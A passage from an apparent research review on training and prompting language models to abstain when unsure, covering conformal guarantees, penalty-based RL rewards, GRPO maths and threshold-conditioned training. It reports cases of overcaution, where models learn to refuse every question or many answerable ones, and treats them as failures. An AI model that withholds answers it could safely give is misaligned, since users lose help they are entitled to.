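A small number of labels gives most of the benefit. For the released OLMo 3 7B, at a threshold of 0.75 on questions from both sets, the rule scored −0.887 with raw P(True), −0.042 with 100 labelled TriviaQA questions, 0.023 with 200, and 0.036 with 2,540.

### Guaranteeing an error rate

Conformal abstention also uses labelled examples to set a threshold, but it starts from an acceptable error rate, α, and comes with a statistical guarantee. According to *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues based their version on the similarity between a model's repeated answers to a question, and guaranteed a limit on its rate of false answers. The guarantee holds for any distribution of questions, as long as new questions come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

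Some methods limit the share of wrong answers among those the model gives to a chosen level α. If α is at most 1 − t, the model scores on average at least as well as it would by always abstaining, though it may still give some answers that it should withhold. A penalty of 9, for example, corresponds to α = 0.1.

Other methods limit the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses this kind of limit and notes that a system that always abstains satisfies it. The guarantee therefore covers safety but doesn't show that the system is useful.

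Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out how much any such method must abstain. Suppose a model that answers everything is wrong on a share μ of questions, and the answers it gives may be wrong at most a share α of the time. If it answers a share p of the questions, its errors among those are at most αp. Even if every withheld answer was wrong, they account for at most 1 − p more. So μ can't exceed αp + (1 − p), which gives

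share withheld = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

In one of Kotte's examples, a model with 72 billion parameters extracts names from text with an error rate of 24%. To reach 10%, it must abstain on at least (0.24 − 0.10)/0.90 = 15.6% of inputs. A model with 3 billion parameters and an error rate of 42% must abstain on at least 35.6%.

These minimums assume perfect ranking of answers, and real systems abstain much more. Zong and colleagues set guaranteed thresholds on GPT-5 mini's stated confidence, using a fifth of PopQA for calibration. The model was wrong on about 55% of the questions, so perfect ranking would let it answer about half of them at α = 0.1, but no threshold qualified, so the rule withheld every answer. At α = 0.2, perfect ranking would allow about 56% coverage, but the rule reached only 16–25%, depending on the prompt. The gap comes partly from the safety margin that the guarantee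 requires and partly from stated confidence that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough.

The guarantee also fails when the questions change, as Moon's threshold did. When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another where the model's error rate was above the target, the system exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases.

### Calculating expected utility outside the model

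Many decisions have more than two options and no fixed payoffs. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) extends the outside calculation to such cases. In one of its test problems, a farmer chooses which crop to plant. Wang and colleagues suggest *DeLLMa* as a possible remedy for the failures in RiskEval.

The model first lists unknown factors that could affect the farmer's income, with a few possible values for each. It then rates each value from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and a program turns the ratings into probabilities. Next, the model ranks sample outcomes by how well they meet the farmer's goal, and a standard statistical method converts the rankings into utilities. Finally, the program calculates each crop's expected utility and picks the crop with the highest.

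DeLLMa raised accuracy on farming and investment decisions by up to 40% over other prompting methods. These results are from 2024, so they don't show how much today's models would gain. The method also treats the unknown factors as independent, which would be wrong if, for instance, a drought both reduced harvests and raised prices. The model supplies both the probabilities and the utilities, and if these are wrong, the choice can be bad even when the arithmetic is exact.

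### Who has the capacity?

A model combined with a threshold program can have agency in the functional sense used here, even if the model alone doesn't. The model produces an estimate, and the program compares it with the threshold and acts on the result. Success with an outside rule is therefore evidence that the model's estimate is usable, but not that the model can apply a threshold itself or would choose to.

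Prompt chaining is a closer case, because the model carries out every step and makes the final choice. The outside program only sets the order of the steps and what information each one receives. The gains from chaining are better evidence that the model has the separate abilities, but the model still depends on the program to combine them.

For a product with one known penalty for errors, it makes little practical difference where the threshold is applied. A company that has labelled examples and stable questions can use a program, which is inexpensive to run and easy to inspect. This is harder for a general assistant, because someone has to supply a penalty for every question. As Wu and colleagues point out, risk in medicine often appears as a description of the patient, such as a list of other illnesses. A threshold program can't infer from that description that an error would be more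 serious. A developer could ask a language model to set the penalty, but then the system's sensitivity to risk would depend on how well that model judges the stakes.

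## Does rewarding "I don't know" in training teach a model when to abstain?

A rule applied outside the model can only use the confidence the model already has, and most prompts don't remove its tendency to answer. Developers can change that tendency through training, by rewarding abstention more than a wrong answer. In several experiments, small models trained this way learned to decline many questions they would have got wrong. But each model learned a single level of caution, set by its reward, and some stopped answering altogether.

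### Why ordinary training favours guessing

Under ordinary exam marking, a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, so a wrong guess scores the same as a blank. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is then never the best reply, whatever the test-taker believes, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday will earn the point about once in 365 tries, while a blank always earns 0.

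The argument is about tests, but it applies directly to training that uses the same scoring. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, each reply receives a reward, and training makes highly rewarded replies more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check compares each reply with a known answer, usually giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

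GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, samples a group of replies to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model gives eight replies to one question, of which two are right, two are "I don't know" and four are wrong. The table compares each reward with the group average, before the division.

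| Reply | Reward, 1 or 0 | Relative to average | Reward with λ = 1 | Relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (2) | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +1.25 |
| "I don't know" (2) | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Wrong (4) | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.75 |

The usual reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so training discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer. If errors instead score −1, training encourages "I don't know" on this question. *TruthRL* (2025) compared these two rewards under GRPO. Abstention quickly fell to almost zero with the first reward but stayed at a meaningful level with the second.

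### What reasoning training did to abstention

Training models to reason appears to have made them worse at declining unanswerable questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include such questions. One example asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. On questions where they should have abstained, two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, did so 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they were built from. The drop also appeared in math and science, the subjects that reasoning training focuses on.

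These two models are indirect evidence about RLVR, because both learned to reason by imitating text from other models. Tülu 3 is a better test because its developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. Abstention improved through the first two stages for most kinds of unanswerable question, then fell after the RLVR stage.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) saw a similar effect in *Abstain-R1* when they left unanswerable questions out of a 3-billion-parameter model's training. After training, the model got 67.5% of answerable questions right, up from 48.8%, but abstained on only 4.4% of unanswerable ones, down from 9.4%.

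Longer reasoning didn't help either. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens, the model became more accurate, but it abstained about as often as before on one set of unanswerable math problems and less often on another. It often expressed doubt in its reasoning but left that doubt out of its final answer.

Spotting a faulty question is a different task from applying a threshold, so these results show only that reasoning training can weaken abstention.

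### Adding a penalty for wrong answers

Mohamadi and colleagues, who found that the 11 models they tested barely responded to penalties stated in prompts, put the penalty into training instead. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, is RLVR with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. These rewards match the scoring game with an error penalty, so the threshold t is the same.

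The researchers first tried it on knights and knaves puzzles, in which knights make only true statements and knaves make only false ones. The model has to work out which characters are knights from what they say. The researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 puzzles, with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The prompt allowed the models to say "I don't know" but didn't mention the penalty, so they could learn about it only from the rewards.

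The model trained with no penalty (λ = 0) answered nearly every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. The researchers report that errors fell below 2% at penalties of 1, 2 and 5, where the models abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. The true error rate for λ = 1 may be nearer 3%, because in another of their tests that model answered 77.5% of puzzles correctly and abstained on 19.5%.

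The second experiment used Qwen3.5-4B and the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives the results on 2,538 problems, with 16 replies to each. The last two columns are calculated from the shares of correct and wrong answers.

| Training penalty | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy on answered questions | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
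| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% | 0.77 | −0.26 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% | 95.8% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

With a 10-point penalty for each error, the λ = 0 model scores 0.885 − 10 × 0.114, or about −0.26 per problem, so it would score higher if it never answered. The λ = 10 model scores 0.629 − 10 × 0.0275, or about 0.35.

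Most of that improvement comes from having any penalty at all. Raising the training penalty from 0 to 1 increases the score at λ = 10 by about half a point, and raising it from 1 to 10 adds only another tenth. Compared with the λ = 5 model, the most cautious model gives about 19 fewer correct answers and 2.5 fewer wrong ones per 100 problems, so it is the better choice only if the penalty for an error is more than about 7.6 points.

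The researchers chose the best checkpoint of each model using the same problems they report, so the scores are slightly higher than they would be on new problems. Their grader also marked some right answers wrong because of notation, such as a different command for writing a fraction. Correcting these errors would raise the scores at λ = 10 to about −0.13 for the λ = 0 model and 0.40 for the λ = 10 model, so the conclusion wouldn't change.

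### Do the models abstain on the right questions?

A model that declined problems at random would also make fewer errors, although its accuracy on the rest wouldn't rise. To check whether the trained models were declining hard problems, Mohamadi and colleagues gave the declined problems to the λ = 0 model, which almost always answers. It was right on only 33.6% of the 154 problems that the λ = 1 model usually declined, compared with 88.5% of all problems. So the λ = 1 model was declining problems that were hard for this kind of model.

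The λ = 0 model correctly answered 75.2% of the 878 problems that the λ = 10 model usually declined. At λ = 10, answering needs a 90.9% chance of success to break even, so giving the λ = 0 model's answers to all 878 would have lost about 1.7 points per problem on average. Some of these problems were probably still safe to answer.

It is less clear how the models decide when to abstain. Hard puzzles contain more nested "if" and "if and only if" statements, so a model could learn to decline puzzles that look complicated without estimating its own chance of solving them. The token limit was another cue, because the prompt told the puzzle model to say "I don't know" if it couldn't finish in time. Before training, the model reached its limit of 4,096 tokens on about 90% of hard puzzles and 25% of easy ones.

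The researchers also read 44 replies that ended in abstention. In 59% of them, the model cited time or effort, for example that the puzzle was taking too long. In another 23% it called the puzzle too hard, and in 14% it had reached a dead end such as a contradiction. In these puzzles, "I don't know" often means the model has stopped searching. Stopping can be a sensible response to a penalty, since the alternative may be to guess, but it differs from doubting an answer the model has already found.

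On one puzzle, the λ = 0 model wrote "I think I'm stuck here" and then gave a wrong answer, while the λ = 1 model also got stuck but abstained. Over repeated attempts at this puzzle, wrong answers fell from 48.4% at λ = 0 to 7.8% at λ = 1. The researchers say that such self-monitoring language never appears at λ = 0, but it does in this transcript. This suggests that the model could already notice it was stuck, and that training changed what it did next.

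### Asking the most cautious model first

A developer who has trained several of these models can combine them in a cascade. A program first sends each question to the model trained with a penalty of λ = 10. If that model abstains, the program tries the models trained with penalties of 5, 2, 1 and 0 in turn and returns the first answer it gets. Easy questions usually need only one query, while hard ones may need five.

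On the puzzles, the cascade got 88.1% right with an average of 2.2 queries, compared with about 84% for the λ = 0 model alone. On MATH, the researchers also tried stopping the cascade early. The scores in the last two columns are again calculated from their results.

| Models in the cascade | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Average queries | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
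| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 10, 5 | 82.6% | 12.0% | 5.4% | 1.34 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| 10, 5, 2 | 86.7% | 7.1% | 6.2% | 1.46 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1 | 88.5% | 4.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 90.0% | 0.1% | 10.0% | 1.58 | 0.80 | −0.10 |

The full cascade is useful when nearly every question needs an answer. The λ = 0 model reaches 91.1% by answering each problem 16 times and taking the most common answer, and the full cascade comes close to that with about a tenth of the queries. When wrong answers are heavily penalized, the full cascade scores poorly (below zero at λ = 10) because its later models answer questions that the earlier ones declined.

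A developer can also adjust the system to the stakes by choosing where the cascade stops. This scores about as well as the one model trained for the penalty, with 0.82 against 0.81 at λ = 1 and 0.35 for both at λ = 10. The program sets the stopping point, so none of the models has to adjust to the stakes itself.

Asking a single model again also turns some abstentions into answers, because its replies vary. The λ = 1 puzzle model was right on 77.5% of puzzles on the first attempt. Repeating the question until the model answered, up to 64 times, raised that to 92.5%, but it also raised wrong answers from about 3% to 7%. If a right answer earns one point, the 15 extra right answers per 100 puzzles outweigh the four extra wrong ones only when the penalty for an error is less than about 3.75 points. If the penalty is higher, the program should accept the first "I don't know".

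### How a model stops answering altogether

At λ = 20, the puzzle model learned to abstain on everything. This was too cautious, even for a penalty that calls for 95% confidence. When the researchers scored the λ = 10 model with a penalty of 20, it averaged 0.559 points per puzzle, while the λ = 20 model scored 0. Training at λ = 20 had therefore missed a much better policy that the same starting model could learn.

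The λ = 10 model nearly did the same. About a quarter of the way through training, it was abstaining on 97% of easy puzzles, but by the end it abstained on only about 10% of them.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *KARL* how such a collapse can start. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on factual questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with a penalty of 1. Early in training, many groups of sampled replies contained wrong answers and abstentions but no right answer. In such a group, "I don't know" always has the highest reward, so each such group pushes the model towards abstaining. The researchers call this the "abstention trap".

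A lower penalty doesn't weaken that push under GRPO. Suppose a share a of the replies in a group are abstentions and the rest are wrong. The average reward is −λ(1 − a), so abstaining is λ(1 − a) above average. The standard deviation is λ√(a(1 − a)), which gives

advantage of abstaining = λ(1 − a) / (λ√(a(1 − a))) = √((1 − a)/a)

When a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, the size of the penalty for an error cancels out. If two replies in eight are abstentions and the other six are wrong, each abstention has an advantage of about 1.7, whether the penalty is 0.1 points or 100. The model can learn how large the penalty is relative to the reward for a right answer only from groups that also contain right answers, and a model that is rarely right produces few of them.

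Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The push towards abstaining therefore grows with λ, which may be why their puzzle model recovered at λ = 10 but not at λ = 20.

Once a model abstains on everything, it can't recover through this kind of training, because all replies in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model stops changing. Gao and colleagues saw this happen when they updated the model on batches of 64. Larger batches of 128 and 256 also caused a less severe early drop in accuracy.

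The opposite failure, in which the model never abstains, has a similar cause. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite-3.3-2B, a small IBM model, on math problems with a reward that scored abstaining above a wrong answer, but the trained model never abstained. Before training, it had abstained on only 0.03% of problems. A group of eight replies would therefore include an abstention only about once in 400 groups, so there was almost never one to reward during training.

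### Changing the reward to keep models answering

Gao and colleagues try to avoid the trap with a reward that depends on the whole group of replies to a question. If at least one reply is right, they treat the question as within the model's knowledge, and wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If no reply is right, abstaining earns +1 and a wrong answer earns −1. In the first stage of training, half the questions use the ordinary 1-or-0 reward, under which a group with no right answer has no effect. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward.

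The table compares this method with the alternatives for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions. The fixed-penalty row uses the same reward as *TruthRL*. The scores are calculated from the other columns.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −0.17 | −1.27 |
| 1-or-0 reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 0.13 | −0.75 |
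| Fixed penalty of 1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 0.26 | −0.07 |

KARL gets the best result on the researchers' own measure, which combines accuracy, errors and abstention in one number without a stated penalty for errors. Compared with the fixed penalty, KARL gives 7.8 more correct answers per 100 questions but also 5.2 more wrong ones. If a correct answer earns 1 point, KARL is therefore better only when an error loses less than 1.5 points. On three datasets that the model hadn't trained on, the limits are about 2.8, 3.4 and 9 points, so KARL is better there over a wider range of penalties.

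KARL answers more because of how its reward works. Suppose a model always answers and is right 20% of the time on some question. The chance that eight replies include at least one right answer is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, so training will usually penalize "I don't know" on that question. But if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, answering that question loses 3 points on average. One right answer in several attempts shows that the model may have the knowledge, but not that it is reliable enough to answer.

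Jha and colleagues kept a simple reward and varied what abstaining earns. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r, so the earlier rule for paid abstentions simplifies to

q > (1 + r)/2

An abstention reward of 0 gives a threshold of 0.5, and a reward of 0.3 gives 0.65, the same threshold as λ ≈ 1.9. The researchers trained two models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams.

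| r | Threshold t | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen3-4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41% |

The top row matches what the theory predicts. A blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so a model has no reason to abstain at a threshold of 0.25, and neither model did. Above 0.25, both models abstained more as the threshold rose.

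Granite lost very little reward by abstaining on every question at r = 0.3. Always abstaining earns 0.30 per question under that reward, and Granite's r = 0 version, which still answered about a fifth of the questions, would have earned about 0.32. Qwen3-4B can answer more questions correctly, so it had more to gain from answering selectively, and its r = 0.3 version earned 0.50. The test set had only around 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

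To give Granite examples of abstaining before training it on math problems, Jha and colleagues fine-tuned it on medical questions, with "I don't know" as the target answer for a random 30%. After reinforcement learning with r = −0.5, it abstained on 39% of the math problems and got 35% right and 26% wrong. The researchers point out that this halved the original model's errors. But the version that was never taught to abstain improved to 66% right and 34% wrong, and it scores higher unless the penalty for an error is more than about 3.9 points.

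### Rewarding a model for naming what is missing

An abstention is more useful if the model explains it. Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on roughly 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. One question in the paper asks for x² + y but never defines y. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3 points, and correctly naming the missing information earns another 0.7. A second language model checks the explanation against a reference. On an answerable question, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1.

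Before this training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on worked examples of abstaining and explaining. After both stages, it abstained on 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and named what was missing on 55.1%, up from 0.6%. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, but it refused 20.4% of them, slightly more than before.

Without the penalty for needless refusals, the model refused 36.2% of answerable questions, and its accuracy on them dropped to 46.1%. Part of the improvement didn't need training, since adding five worked examples to the original model's prompt raised abstention on unanswerable questions to 59.2%.

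This reward teaches a model to spot faulty questions, rather than to weigh the harm of a wrong answer. If a question is clearly answerable but the model doesn't know the answer, a guess scores at least 0 and admitting ignorance loses a point, so the model should guess, however unlikely it is to be right. Abstaining scores better only when the question is likely to be faulty. For example, if a model has a 50% chance of answering an answerable question correctly, and would correctly explain the fault in an unanswerable one, it should abstain only if it is at least 60% sure that the question is unanswerable.

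Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, used a similar reward for questions about dates. In one example, GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre as the husband of the actress Anna Karina in 1966–67, when she was unmarried. Recognising that a question was unanswerable earned the model 1 point, an exact answer to an answerable question earned 2, and a wrong answer or needless refusal earned 0. Reinforcement learning improved the detection of unanswerable questions by 20% over fine-tuning on examples alone. But the researchers found a trade-off between abstaining and overall accuracy, and signs of overconfidence after both kinds of training.

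### One level of caution per model

Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether learned caution carries over to new questions. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA with several penalties and tested it on MedQA, which shares no questions with MedMCQA and uses long descriptions of patients instead of short factual prompts. The last two columns compare each model with the λ = 0 model, both under the penalty in the first column.

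| Training penalty | Threshold t | MedMCQA: answered / accuracy on those | MedQA: answered / accuracy on those | MedQA score | MedQA score of λ = 0 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 54% / 59.3% | 76% / 56.6% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 21% / 75.5% | 26% / 72.8% | 0.05 | −0.43 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 7% / 87.0% | 6% / 85.7% | 0.01 | −1.85 |

On the unseen questions, models trained with a higher penalty still answered less often and more accurately, and each model's accuracy stayed above its threshold. The models avoided large losses but gained little, because a model that gets only about half of these questions right can safely answer few of them at a penalty of 5. The λ = 10 model abstained on 99.5% of MedQA. This may have been close to the right policy, unlike the collapse on the puzzles, because the model needed 90.9% accuracy to justify answering and none of the less cautious models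 got above 87.0%.

The abstention rate didn't transfer exactly to the new format. The λ = 1 model answered 54% of MedMCQA questions but 76% of MedQA questions, although the λ = 0 model scored about the same on both sets. The new format made the λ = 1 model answer more often without making it much more likely to be right, so a developer would need to recheck the abstention rate for each new kind of question.

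Prompting alone didn't produce this caution. Before the penalty training, raising the stated penalty from 1 to 5 changed the model's abstention rate on MedMCQA from 6.6% to 5.9%. The training took little compute, 21.5 to 33 GPU-hours for each model. But these models are small, as in most of the other experiments, and larger ones may respond differently.

The prompts in the medical and MATH experiments stated the penalty, but each model's training used only one value. The model could earn the full reward without using the number, so training gave it no incentive to adjust its caution to the penalty. In the terms used for strategic agency, these models' choices depend on their uncertainty, but the developer sets the stakes in advance.

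That choice lowers the model's score when the stakes change. On MATH, the λ = 10 model scores 0.60 when the penalty for an error is 1 point, compared with 0.81 for the model trained at that penalty, because it withholds many answers that were worth giving. A general assistant that handles both low-stakes and high-stakes questions would need either several models and a way to choose between them, or one model that adjusts its caution to the penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on a mixture of penalties, but it adjusted its caution only weakly.

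## Can one model learn to follow whatever threshold it is given?

Unlike a fixed-penalty model, a threshold-conditioned model gets its threshold only when it is used. The prompt might ask for 50% confidence on a quiz question and 95% on a drug dose, and the same weights have to answer more freely on the quiz question. No outside program compares a score with t afterwards, so the model itself has to estimate its chance of being right, compare that estimate with the threshold, and decide whether to answer. A threshold-conditioned model is therefore the closest test of whether training can produce the capacity that RiskEval found missing.

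### Two early failures

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried the most direct method, which they call Explicit Risk Thresholding. For each training question, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated t and the matching penalty in the prompt, and used that penalty in the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on competition math problems and tested it on AIME 2024, a hard US high-school competition.

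The model gave fewer wrong answers as training went on, but it abstained about equally often at every t. Even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, it declined too many problems and often did worse than a model trained with a standard binary reward (+1 for a correct reply, −1 for an incorrect one). At t = 1 it still gave some wrong answers. Wu, Liu and colleagues concluded that random thresholds make training too noisy for the model to learn a coherent strategy. Their experiment was only preliminary, with results for 60 training steps, and they then turned to training models to state their confidence.

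Mohamadi and colleagues found a weak response to the stated penalty. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on MATH, drawing the penalty from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stating it in each prompt. The model abstained more often at each higher penalty, but its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest. The rate rose by 34 points across models each trained with one fixed penalty.

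Their explanation starts from a model that ignores the stated penalty. Such a model still earns some average reward, and because the five penalties are equally common, that average depends only on their mean:

average reward = share correct − 3.6 × share wrong

The best policy for this model is to treat every question as if λ were 3.6, which corresponds to t = 0.78. To see how close the real model, trained with varying penalties, came to this policy, the researchers trained another model with λ fixed at 3.6. The fixed-penalty model scored slightly higher, so the real model gained almost nothing from reading the penalty.

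Comparing 8 points with 34 somewhat exaggerates the loss, though. More than half of the 34 points comes from the step between the λ = 5 and λ = 10 models, and that extra caution raised the score at λ = 10 only from 0.30 to 0.35. A single model could vary by much less than 34 points and still make most of the valuable adjustments.

### How GRPO hides the size of the penalty

He and colleagues trace the failure of Explicit Risk Thresholding to the algorithm. As in the abstention trap, when a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, GRPO cancels out the penalty by dividing by the standard deviation. The same happens in any group with exactly two different rewards, because the standard deviation and each reply's distance from the average are both proportional to the gap between the rewards. Dividing one by the other removes the gap, so the advantages depend only on how many replies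 get each reward. The table shows the calculation for a group that is half wrong answers and half abstentions.

| | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty λ | 1 | 9 |
| Average reward | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Advantages with the division | ±1 | ±1 |
| Advantages without the division | ±0.5 | ±4.5 |

In both columns, training correctly favours abstaining over being wrong, so it may not be obvious why the size matters. It matters because the model's final behaviour on an uncertain question depends on the balance of many such pushes. Take the smallest possible group, with one reply that answers and one that abstains. The answer is right with probability q, in which case the group pushes the model towards answering, and otherwise it pushes the model towards abstaining. Without the division, a right answer produces a push of 0.5 and a wrong one a push of λ/2. On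 balance, training favours answering when

q × 0.5 > (1 − q) × λ/2, which means q > λ/(1 + λ) = t

With the division, both pushes equal 1, so training favours answering whenever q is above 0.5, whatever threshold the prompt states.

Larger groups can contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, in which case the standardised advantages still depend somewhat on the penalty. In a group with two right answers, two abstentions and four wrong answers, the advantage of abstaining is about 0.30 at λ = 1 and 0.89 at λ = 9. But He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Eventually most groups contained only one reward value and so provided no training signal.

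Their best evidence for this diagnosis is that when they put the division back into their own method and changed nothing else, the abstention curves for thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 almost coincided, as they did in their reproduction of Explicit Risk Thresholding. Another result fits the diagnosis less well. When they doubled the group size for Explicit Risk Thresholding from 8 to 16 replies, more of the groups on math problems kept all three outcomes, but the curves still largely overlapped. The information left in those groups was therefore either too weak to use or not the only thing missing.

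### Same best decision, different training

RLEC (Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets), the method proposed by He and colleagues, subtracts the group's average reward but skips the division. Updates therefore reflect the full size of the penalty, which grows without limit as t approaches 1. All thresholds share the same weights, so a few groups with a high t can dominate an update and make training unstable.

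To control this, the researchers multiply every reward by (1 − t)^b, where b is a number they choose. A correct answer earns (1 − t)^b, a wrong one loses t(1 − t)^(b − 1), and an abstention still earns 0.

| b | Correct / wrong at t = 0.1 | Correct / wrong at t = 0.5 | Correct / wrong at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / −0.11 | 1 / −1 | 1 / −9 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 / −0.11 | 0.71 / −0.71 | 0.32 / −2.85 |
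| 1 | 0.9 / −0.1 | 0.5 / −0.5 | 0.1 / −0.9 |

The expected reward for answering is

(1 − t)^(b − 1) × (q − t)

The first factor is always positive, so answering has a positive expected reward exactly when q > t. The best policy is therefore the same for every b, but training has a limited number of updates, and the size of each update depends on the size of the rewards. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. With b = 0, answering loses an expected 4 points at t = 0.9 and gains 0.44 at t = 0.1, so the strict threshold has nine times as much influence on the shared weights. With b = 1, the expected loss and gain are both 0.4, which makes training more balanced, but the pressure to abstain at t = 0.9 is only a tenth as strong as with b = 0.

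The experiments showed both effects. With b fixed at 0, the model began to distinguish the thresholds early, but its abstention rate swung sharply. With b fixed at 1, the curves for different thresholds nearly coincided. With b at 0.5, they separated only after about 400 steps. RLEC therefore raises b steadily during training:

b = current step / total steps

The model gets a strong signal while it is learning to tell thresholds apart and smaller, steadier updates later.

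The evidence for this schedule is much weaker than the evidence for dropping the division. He and colleagues score each model with the b = 1 rewards, averaged over thresholds from 0 to 0.9. A model that always abstains scores 0. Across all test questions, the schedule scored 0.214, slightly below b = 0 and b = 0.5, which both scored 0.222. The researchers preferred the schedule because it best preserved the model's ability to answer. The difference was clearest on AIME, where the model trained with the schedule got 19.8% right when it had to answer every question, compared with 16.3% for b = 0 and 15.6% for b = 0.5. They trained each version only once, so differences of this size could be chance.

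### What RLEC achieved

He et al. trained two base models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 15,000 competition math problems and 15,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each HotpotQA question came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers had sometimes removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it. The prompt told the model to give a final answer only if its confidence was at least a threshold t, such as 0.7, and otherwise to reply "I am not sure". One training question in ten used t = 0, and the rest used thresholds drawn evenly from 0 to 0.9.

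On eight benchmarks, raising the threshold t from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the 4B model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and its accuracy on answered questions from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with the ordinary reward, the fixed penalty of *TruthRL*, or Explicit Risk Thresholding hardly changed over the same range.

The model does respond to the threshold, but its 81% accuracy on the questions it answered is below the 90% that the prompt asked for. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 55 right and 26 wrong at t = 0.1, and about 41 right and 10 wrong at t = 0.9. With the penalty of 9 that matches t = 0.9, its behaviour at that threshold scores about −0.46 per question, whereas its behaviour at t = 0.1 would have scored about −1.8. The adjustment avoided most of the loss, but the model still scored worse than if it had always abstained.

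The 30B model came much closer. Over the ten thresholds tested, its accuracy on all the questions it answered fell short of the target by an average of 0.001. Even if the whole shortfall occurred at t = 0.9, accuracy there would have been about 89%. But easy math problems raise the overall accuracy, which can hide poor decisions on particular kinds of question. The table compares RLEC with ordinary training on the researchers' score.

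| Questions | 4B, ordinary reward | 4B, RLEC | 30B, ordinary reward | 30B, RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight benchmarks | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.195 | 0.261 |
| GSM8K | 0.480 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.504 |
| AIME 2024 | −0.162 | 0.056 | −0.169 | 0.091 |
| GPQA | −0.090 | −0.016 | 0.026 | 0.112 |
| SimpleQA Verified | −0.213 | −0.107 | −0.309 | −0.132 |

On GSM8K both models are right more than 90% of the time, so they have little to gain from abstaining. The improvement is largest on AIME, where performance rises from well below the always-abstain baseline to above it.

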